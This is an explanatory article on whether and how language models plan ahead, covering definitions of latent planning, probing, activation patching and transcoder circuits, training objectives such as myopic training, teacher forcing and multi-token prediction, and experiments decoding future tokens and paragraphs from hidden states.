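# Planning and long-range coherence in language model generation

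## How a language model writes, and what counts as planning

In research on language models, planning means that a model internally represents something it will write later and uses that representation to choose the words that come before it. Language models produce text in small pieces, one after another, with no separate step for deciding where a sentence or a story will end. Yet their couplets rhyme, their arguments reach the conclusions stated at the start, and the characters in their stories mostly keep their names. Planning could explain some of this coherence, but some of it could just as well come from later sentences adapting to earlier ones. The finished text looks the same either way, so researchers have had to look inside the models.

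### From probabilities to text

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. For the opening "So long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Models that generate text this way, with each output becoming part of the next input, are called autoregressive and are the most common kind. They work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Experimenters often take the most probable token each time instead of sampling, so that the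 same prompt always gives the same text.

The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) takes as its starting point:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example, the probability that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

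The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts by an author who outlines everything first. The formula therefore does not prove that a language model cannot look ahead, although people sometimes take it as proof. An accurate next-token probability depends on what is likely to come later. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with "an", and most of those concern accountants or auditors. The chain rule leaves open how a network computes this probability. The network could first compute the likely noun and then the article that suits it, or it could have learned a shortcut straight from "financial records" to "an".

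### Layers, hidden states and attention

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state, and the running sum across layers at one position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

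Inside a layer, a feedforward network (also called an MLP) works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For position i, one unit of attention, called a head, computes

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ i

where vⱼ is a "value" vector computed from the hidden state at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ determines how much of it goes into the sum. The weight comes from comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from position j: the better they match, the larger the weight. Each layer has many heads, and different heads can pick up different relations between words. The condition j ≤ i means that no position ever draws on a later one.

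Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". At "it", neither ending exists yet, and attention gives large weights to both "chicken" and "road", so the hidden state there may carry aspects of both. A hidden state can therefore hold several possibilities that the text so far leaves open, so it is awkward to speak of "the" plan at a position even where there is one.

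### Two routes from an earlier step to a later one

An earlier step can affect a later one through the text: the program draws a token, and the token becomes input to everything that follows. It can also do so through the hidden states of earlier positions, which later positions draw on through attention. Since attention never looks forward, those hidden states do not change when new tokens arrive, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out. Programs exploit this by keeping the results in what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) defines it as the stored attention keys and values of all past tokens at every layer. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the cache as the model's memory and writes each step as

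(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the cache after step t, xₜ is the newest token, and oₜ is the final vector that determines the probabilities for the next token. A representation of a later word could therefore form at one position, stay in the cache for ten tokens and affect the choice of the eleventh, without leaving a trace in the text before then.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache's keys and values contain nothing beyond the hidden states they come from. Those states follow deterministically from the tokens, so a program that deletes the cache and feeds the same text through the model again gets the same states back. The only outside input during generation is the outcome of each random draw, which is visible in the text. Any information in an internal plan could therefore, in principle, be recomputed from the text and the model. To find out whether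 a plan affects later text through the hidden states or through the words already written, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed, for instance by altering a hidden state while leaving every written word in place.

The architecture also limits where a plan can form. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so information passed between positions can only move up through the layers. What a position computes in its top layer affects later positions only through the token sampled there. A useful plan therefore has to form in a lower layer, with enough layers above it for later positions to act on it. Stored states never change, so the plan's representation stays in the cache even if the model then samples a token that doesn't fit the plan. Later positions can give that representation more or less weight depending on the text so far.

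### Definitions of planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. Forward planning creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of "goal tokens" at later ones. Backward planning uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning is implicit if the representations are part of the model's hidden activations. It is explicit if they are part of the model's output, where anyone can read them, as when a model writes an outline or reasons in words before it answers. Maar and colleagues call planning successful when the early representation causally contributes to the goal tokens and the tokens in between make the goal tokens more likely.

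Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use "latent" for what Maar and colleagues call implicit, and set two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a token or concept t that

- causes the model to output t at some position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that t is not simply the next token; and
- causes the model to output a context that "licenses" t, meaning words that prepare a place for it, as "an" does for "accountant".

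They require causal evidence because earlier work often treated successful prediction as evidence of planning. Their counterexample is a model that outputs the even numbers in order (0, 2, 4, 6, ...). A researcher could probably predict many later tokens from its hidden states, but the task needs no planning because the model only has to add two to the last number at each step. A model that always outputs the same token is even more predictable, and it doesn't need to plan either.

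Another of Hanna and Ameisen's examples meets the first condition and probably fails the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have a representation of Austin when it processes the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word in between, "is", would be the likely next word whatever the capital was called. Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as latent planning.

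Their strict definition suits a study of mechanisms, but for the coherence of long texts, the forward half also matters by itself. Suppose a model had chosen the ending of a story three paragraphs early, and nothing in those paragraphs hinted at it. Under the strict definition, this would not be planning, but the model would still have chosen content in advance, and a reader trying to predict or monitor its output would want to know.

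In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) offer a third definition, a test on single internal features. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing it at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later token from the output. If suppression works only right before the later token appears, they call the behaviour improvisation. The test is strict about timing but looser than the other two definitions in one respect, because it requires the words in between to change without checking that the original ones led up to the goal. An intervention could therefore pass just by making the model write a different sentence.

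Nainani and colleagues also use a "can't say" category for cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the feature may then reflect attention to that earlier occurrence, and for cases where the intervention turns the output into nonsense. In one programming task, the word "for" was already in the prompt, and suppressing the features for it made a line of code invalid. They declined to call this planning, although it met the formal criteria.

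### What the tools can and cannot prove

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. The simplest version computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and training adjusts W and b. To look for planning, researchers collect hidden states from early positions, label each with a word the model wrote later, train the probe on some of these examples, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the hidden state contains information that predicts the later word. If it does badly, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot extract.

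Even an accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories and asked each model to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the hidden states at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the original animal did not change.

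The probe most likely picked up hints in the prompt that correlate with the animal, at a position before the model had selected one. Hanna and Ameisen caution that Llama-3 8B responded to the swap more than the other models did, and that if the choice depends on several features, an intervention has to target all of them. They also note that the sentences did little to prepare for the animal. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

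The swap in that experiment is an example of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output moves towards what the first prompt would have produced. The text of the second prompt stays the same, so any change in the output comes through the hidden states. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses separate terms for what probing and patching find. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a probe can predict the later word much better than from other positions. A "causally active planning site" is one where patching redirects the output. In the paper's rhyming experiments, many models had a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but only one had a causally active planning site. Patching in either zeros or hidden states from an unrelated sentence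 about the weather rarely if ever produced the target rhymes, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

Patching results can also be misleading. Replacing the hidden state of a prompt word in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word, so an effect there may reflect the model's record of the prompt and have little to do with any choice of what to write. If patching a position has no effect, the plan may be elsewhere or spread over several positions. Ma and Rui warn that a patched state might influence the output only because someone inserted it, while ordinary generation doesn't use that position.

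In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to a hidden state to shift it in one direction while leaving the rest of its content alone. Maar and colleagues take the mean hidden state over prompts that lead to one kind of word, subtract the mean over prompts that lead to another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token position. If a word several tokens later changes to the intended kind, and the words before it change to suit, then a representation at that position can control both. Adding a goal in this way shows how a model behaves once it has one, but does not establish that it forms such goals unprompted. Suppressing a representation that the model formed by itself is better evidence on that point, provided the output stays fluent. The strength of the intervention also matters, since a weak one may do nothing and a strong one may make the sentence incoherent.

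A hidden state also mixes many concepts in the same few thousand numbers, a problem that transcoders address. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of one feedforward layer using a much longer vector of mostly zeros. Each entry is a feature, and ideally each feature responds to one concept. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They then draw a circuit, a graph whose arrows measure how strongly each feature raises other features and, eventually, the output. In one such circuit, an "accounting" feature is active just before the model writes "an". Setting such features to zero or multiplying them tests whether the graph is right.

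This is the most detailed of the four methods, and it rests on the most assumptions. A transcoder never reproduces its layer exactly, so the circuit includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it traces what information flows along them but doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Labelling the features requires human judgement. When a feature is missing, it is hard to know why. On sentences about counting animals, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers, and could not tell whether the model lacked the others or the transcoders had missed them.

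### Three explanations of coherent text

Suppose a model writes a story in which a fox appears in the second paragraph, and all the later details fit a fox, including the tail, the den and the frightened hens. This could have happened in three ways.

If the model chose the fox in advance, some hidden state before the word "fox" represents the animal. Changing that state while leaving the text so far unchanged should then produce a different animal. On the stricter definitions of planning, it should also change the words leading up to the animal.

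The choice of a fox may instead have been fixed only when the word was sampled. Before that, a hare or a badger was also reasonably likely. Every later position could then attend to "fox", and the rest of the story adapted to it. If so, restarting the model several times from just before that word should produce several different animals, and changing "fox" to "hare" before letting the model continue should produce an equally coherent story about a hare. The story can look carefully designed because a reader sees only the version in which the later details match.

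The last possibility is that the fox was predictable from the prompt. If the user asked for a story about a raid on a henhouse, nearly every run will contain a fox. The model does not need an early representation of the fox, because it can infer the fox from the prompt at each step, as with the even numbers.

The usual evidence poorly distinguishes cases where the model has chosen an outcome in advance from cases where the prompt makes the outcome obvious. Repeated runs will agree in both cases, and a probe may succeed in both. Interventions work better because later positions can recover from a change to one hidden state if the prompt still contains all the information they need. The best test prompts allow at least two good continuations and require different earlier words for each. This is why so much of the research concerns "a" and "an" or the ends of rhyming lines, and why it is hard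 to extend to a ten-page report, where few words depend so visibly on a later one.

All of the explanations can also apply to the same text. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on short programming problems. The model switched between planning and improvisation from one problem to a similar one, and sometimes from one token to the next.

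## Why training on the next word can reward preparation for later ones

Standard training scores a language model only on how well it predicts each next token. The score doesn't reward planning directly, so a model that plans must have learned to because planning improved some of those predictions. Attention makes this possible because an error on a later token can change what the model learns to compute at an earlier one. But during training the model also reads the true text before each token, which often makes later tokens easy to predict without preparation.

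### How the loss on a later token reaches earlier hidden states

During training, a program feeds the model a text, computes a loss at every position and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The loss at position j, written ℓⱼ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It is near zero when the model was confident and right. The adjustments follow the gradient, which measures how the total loss L would respond to a small change in any part of the computation. For a hidden state hᵢ below the top layer, the gradient is

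∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂hᵢ, summed over all later positions j > i

The first term concerns the token right after position i. The sum covers later positions, which use hᵢ through attention, so their losses depend on it too. Suppose a detective story mentions muddy boots on page one and names the gardener as the culprit a few hundred words later. If some feature computed at "boots" would have made "gardener" more probable, the gradient strengthens the weights that compute it, even if the feature doesn't help predict the word after "boots". But the same weights are used at every position, so the benefit has to outweigh any increase in loss the change causes elsewhere.

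The text is fixed during training, so a model can lower its loss by anticipating what the author wrote, but not by choosing words that make a good ending easier to reach. It may still learn to plan, because human authors plan, and predicting their next word sometimes means anticipating what they will write later.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why hidden states contain information that later positions use. Under pre-caching, the model computes some features because they will be useful later, even though they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that later predictions need, so the model prepares for the future without any extra computation.

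Neither term corresponds exactly to planning. A model can pre-cache an intermediate result in arithmetic without representing any later word. The "accountant" feature that Hanna and Ameisen found just before "an" helps predict the next token, so training would reward it even if no gradient arrived from later positions. Evidence against pre-caching therefore counts only against planning that has no immediate use, such as settling on an ending several sentences early.

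To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. In a myopic model, later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but the gradient computation treats those states as fixed. This removes the sum from the formula above, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. Wu and colleagues call the increase in loss over ordinary training the myopia gap. A large gap means ordinary training relies on pre-caching.

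They first built a task in which pre-caching should pay. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The model copies xₙ when the switch is off, but needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten stored results in its second. Without stored results, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder for a network of that size.

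The ordinary models learned to store the sines. Their loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p, while the myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, the latter being the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the first-layer hidden state at position n, and they could not have computed it from xₙ alone, because xₙ and its sine have almost no linear correlation here. The ordinary models stored the sines even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored values are never used, so gradient descent can evidently train a model to prepare for an event that usually doesn't happen.

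The effect was much smaller in ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version given only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, because all its capacity was available for predicting the next token, but did worse as the passage went on. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what models of this size do.

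They then continued training models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen later found that planning also grew with size in Qwen-3. The Pythia models started from checkpoints with ordinary pretraining, so the gap may partly reflect how well each one adapted to the new training method. Both experiments also used 64-token passages, which are too short to reward preparation across paragraphs. Even the largest model is very small by 2026 standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

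The size of the gap depends on both the task and the model. When Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture on multiplication, the ordinary version correctly answered 99% of problems that multiplied a four-digit number and an eight-digit number, while the myopic version answered 26%. Padding numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which apparently used the extra positions to calculate. With the longer padding, the myopic model's accuracy on the hardest of these problems fell from 39% to 5%. Arithmetic has intermediate results that are useless until the answer begins, and most sentences probably have fewer of these.

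### Teacher forcing and the path-finding failure

Teacher forcing means feeding the model the true text at every training step, whatever it would have written itself. This makes training efficient because the program can compute the losses at all positions at once. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that it can also stop a model from learning to look ahead. They demonstrate this on a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. The model gets the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

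Take a graph with two paths from node 4:

- 4 → 9 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 1 → 8 → 5

If the goal is 5, the correct answer is 4, 1, 8, 5. The only choice is the first step, from 4 to either 9 or 1. This choice is easy when working backwards from the goal, because only 8 leads to 5, only 1 leads to 8, and only 4 leads to 1. A model could trace the path backwards in its hidden states and then write it forwards.

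Teacher forcing does little to train the model to do this. When the model is trained to predict the node after 1, the 1 is already in its input, so it only has to find the connection in the list that begins with 1. It can find the 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the trick, the loss on these tokens is close to zero, and so is the gradient they send back to earlier positions, which leaves only the first step with a useful training signal.

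The loss on that one token gives the model little to learn from. To predict the token correctly, the model has to get every step of the backward search right, and a search with one wrong step usually does no better than a guess. If each of l steps could be any of C operations, there are Cˡ combinations to try. When the losses on later tokens are still useful, they can reward the individual steps.

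Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this in experiments with small transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention. After training on 200,000 examples, the models fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy on new graphs of the same shape was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths. In other words, they chose the first step at random. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. This problem differs from errors accumulating during generation, because the first choice is already a guess.

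Two changes to the training support their diagnosis. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the task, so they were capable of the search. In "teacherless" training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens and asked for the whole path at once. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models solved new examples too, and they learned the later nodes first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also treats this result as evidence against teacher forcing, but notes that teacherless training did not work consistently.

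It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The writer had to think of the backstory first, but a model that sees the conflict and backstory can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction. They conjecture that such a model would invent conflicts and backstories arbitrarily, then force a resolution on them. They did not test this and say it would be hard to test.

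Later results narrow the scope of the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a version of the task in which the model first memorises a single large graph in its weights, instead of being given the connections in the prompt. Ordinary next-token training then works. Models predicted the first step on paths they had not seen, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes, even when that step was the only part of the path they trained on. Writing a story uses information from both places, since much of what a model knows about how conflicts resolve is in its weights, while the particular characters are in the text. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also finds that ordinary language models already hold much information about tokens beyond the next one, and that light fine-tuning can draw it out. So teacher forcing removes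 the incentive for foresight only when the visible text makes the later words easy and the early choice depends on a long hidden calculation.

### Training on the model's own output

After next-word training, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A badly chosen opening can lower the whole answer's score, so training can favour early words that lead to a better answer. In principle, this rewards choosing an outcome and writing towards it, which training to predict a fixed text cannot do directly.

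Reinforcement learning can be mathematically close to supervised training. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed policy gradient, the basis of the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. They proved that if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and no extra term holds the model close to its starting point, the loss is the same as in supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from exploration, because the model finds correct answers that were not in the original data. On a path-star graph, though, a model that guesses the first step would collect the same correct paths that teacher forcing already supplied, with the same easy later tokens, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to discover the backward search.

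Wang and colleagues tested their analysis with a one-layer transformer on a graph of 100 nodes and on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. Supervised training mostly reproduced how often steps occurred together in the data. Policy gradient learned the connections better, but the model's answers kept getting less varied even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. In open-ended writing, a similar loss of variety could look like planning because it would make endings predictable.

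*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes conflicting findings on how much reinforcement learning can add to what a model already does. It also proves that, in the worst case, a training method that sees only final scores may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model. In the experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), results depended heavily on the starting model. A version of Qwen3-8B that already produced the target behaviour 42.8% of the time reached 100%. The base model began at zero and stayed there, even with dense rewards, which give credit along the way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9% and passed 85% with dense rewards, but did not learn the behaviour with sparse ones.

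Reinforcement learning can thus strengthen problem-solving methods that a model already uses occasionally, and some of those methods may involve planning. It is not yet known whether this training also leads hidden states to represent later words earlier or more strongly, because these experiments measured answers, not hidden states. It could have the opposite effect, since a model that is allowed to reason in text before answering can write out the backward path and has less need to compute it in hidden states.

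### Objectives that look beyond the next token

Other researchers have changed the training objective. In *ProphetNet* (2020), Qi, Yan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next several tokens at once, with the stated aim of encouraging it to plan. Multi-token prediction, the version that became standard, comes from *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). At each position, extra output heads predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead from the same hidden states. The model doesn't see the tokens in between, so it cannot use them as a shortcut. After training, it can generate text one token at a time as usual, without the extra heads.

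Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, show how this can produce planning. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models stayed at 50% accuracy with ordinary training but reached 100% when trained to predict one additional token, using half a million examples. Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer model on a smaller graph. The extra head has to predict the goal and reads from the first layer, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads there. Under ordinary training, the signals to the two layers are entangled, and the layers do not learn these separate roles. Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

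They also tried a graph that branches at every step, so that the model can never work out the next node from the visible part of the answer alone. Ordinary training began to work there, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

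Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, found that multi-token prediction failed on path-star graphs with longer paths, even with four extra prediction heads for the longest. They instead used one extra head to predict a summary of the text to come. In its simplest form, the summary lists the upcoming tokens without their order, and models trained to predict it solved the graphs perfectly. Because much of a long text is unpredictable, they also trained a second language model to read from right to left, and trained the forward model to predict the second model's hidden state as the summary.

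Mahajan and colleagues tested the second method on 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens:

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |

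The gains are uneven, and plain next-token training still scored highest on GSM8K. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction did better than learned summaries on most tests. The summary method also roughly doubles the compute required, because it uses a second model. A higher benchmark score does not establish that the model plans more, since a richer training signal could help in other ways.

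Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, come closer to measuring foresight. They train a model so that a small auxiliary network can predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction is perfect, each hidden state must contain everything in the past text that matters for predicting the future. Their models solved nearly all the path-star graphs tested. On Countdown, accuracy was 33% with ordinary training, 57% with multi-token prediction and 59% with their method. Most of the arithmetic mistakes on Countdown were in the last equation, where a model that had gone wrong earlier would write false arithmetic to reach the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan had predicted this sort of forced ending for stories.

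Teoh and colleagues also trained models on simple children's stories and probed their hidden states for tokens up to 20 places ahead. The probes predicted distant tokens better with their method than with ordinary training. Multi-token prediction made the next token harder to predict, and its benefit to the probes shrank quickly with distance. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on general web text, the advantage of Teoh's method nearly disappeared. It averaged 59.2% on benchmarks, against 58.8% for ordinary training, which was still slightly better at predicting the next token. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* also reported mixed results with 7-billion-parameter models, which improved at summarising text but not at multiple-choice questions.

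Developers have nonetheless adopted multi-token prediction in large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3. If researchers find planning in one of these models, they cannot assume that next-token training alone produced it.

Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, used a separate network for planning. They sorted the sentences of Wikipedia articles into clusters of similar content ("writing actions") and trained a planner to predict the clusters of the coming sentences. A small GPT-2 model then received several sampled plans as additional input. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from 25.54 with a plan for one sentence to 25.32 with ten sampled plans of ten sentences each. Five-sentence plans gave nearly all of that improvement, and Mai and colleagues attribute the levelling-off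 to uncertainty about the distant future. For a model this small, knowing the likely topic ten sentences ahead barely helps with the next word, so next-word training offers little reward for predicting it. The longer plans also had no clear effect on how closely the generated articles followed the structure of the real ones.

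## What hidden states reveal about text not yet written

A language model's hidden states contain information about text it has not yet written. This information can be specific enough to identify the exact words in the next two or three tokens, but for the next paragraph or a whole response it mostly concerns the topic, length or type of answer. Researchers extract it with probes and similar decoding methods, which cannot show on their own whether the model uses it.

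The strength of the probe also matters. When a program always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the entire response, so a powerful enough probe could predict every word from the prompt's hidden states by carrying out the rest of the model's computation. Success is informative only if the probe is simple and does better than a guess from the visible text.

### The next few tokens

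In the early paper *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how well one hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, predicts the tokens after the next one. In their example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and they asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

One of their methods was a linear map from that hidden state to the top-layer state at a later position, which the model's own output layer then turns into a word. Another was to transplant the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. The unrelated prompt was either an ordinary phrase or a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out the information. The best layer for each method gave these accuracies:

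| Method | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline that used only counts of token pairs scored 20.1% on the second token. The transplant methods hardly get worse with distance, and one of them improves, because they also receive the correct tokens in between. For example, "City" is much easier to predict after "New York". The linear map doesn't receive those tokens, so it is the better measure of how far ahead one can predict from a single hidden state. Its accuracy falls by almost half between the second token and the fourth.

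Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The trained prompt's accuracy on the second token was 26% when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% when that probability was above 90%. Stock phrases probably explain some of this difference, although names of people and places were no easier than other text.

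Later tokens were easiest to decode from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer. This fits the architecture, since later positions can only use information that earlier positions compute below the top layer. At the end of "Marty McFly from", decoding the early layers gave places such as Boston, while decoding a layer near the top gave "Back to the Future".

### How quickly the information fades

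Ma and Rui ran a similar test on larger and newer models. They took 1,200 passages of general text, had models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families continue them, and trained linear probes to predict the token k steps ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, it was no better in any layer than that of a baseline that uses only token frequency.

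This test was meant as a control for rhyming experiments, in which probes at the line break predicted a rhyme word about eight tokens away far better. A limit of eight tokens is therefore not a property of the models in general. The test is also demanding because the probe must predict the exact token, and most words appear rarely or never in its 1,000 training passages. A hidden state could indicate that a Canadian city is coming up without the probe being able to predict "Toronto".

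Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the range without choosing a word or property to predict. They trained an auxiliary network to compress a whole set of hidden states into a single code from a fixed list. One code, A, summarises all the hidden states of the opening text below the top layer. Another, B, summarises the top-layer state from which the model later produces a particular token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurs together and computed the mutual information

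I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over all pairs of codes a and b

This measure is zero if the two codes are independent, and it grows the more one code narrows down the other. Its value depends on how many codes there are and on what the compression discards, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture for each task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the hidden states of the opening text held the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions after that. A larger model with 300 million parameters showed the same decline.

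In the path-finding task, the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Unlike in the other task, the information about later nodes stayed high. When there were two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states were more informative about the second than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. If so, it learned the kind of search that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn on path-star graphs. Training on several future tokens raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%, but in both tasks it made little difference to how far ahead the hidden states carried information.

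Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared nodes that could explain a link between them. When a model trained to predict the next token wrote one correct path, its hidden states at the prompt also contained information about the other. They contained 7.6 times as much information about this unwritten path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when paths were long. Hidden states can therefore contain information about text the model never writes, so decoding a continuation from them doesn't prove that the model has chosen it over the alternatives.

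### The next paragraph

A blank line between paragraphs is a natural place to look for longer-range information, because the model has finished one topic and must start the next. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues) found that patching the hidden states at this break can transfer much of the content of the paragraph that follows. The follow-up, *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), tried to turn those hidden states into text.

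They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and used two decoders. The first transplants the hidden states at the break into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write. The second is a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a piece of text, which a separate network then converts into words. They compared the results with the paragraph that the model had actually written:

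| Source of the decoded paragraph | Similarity of embeddings | Related subject or closer | Shares some supporting details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
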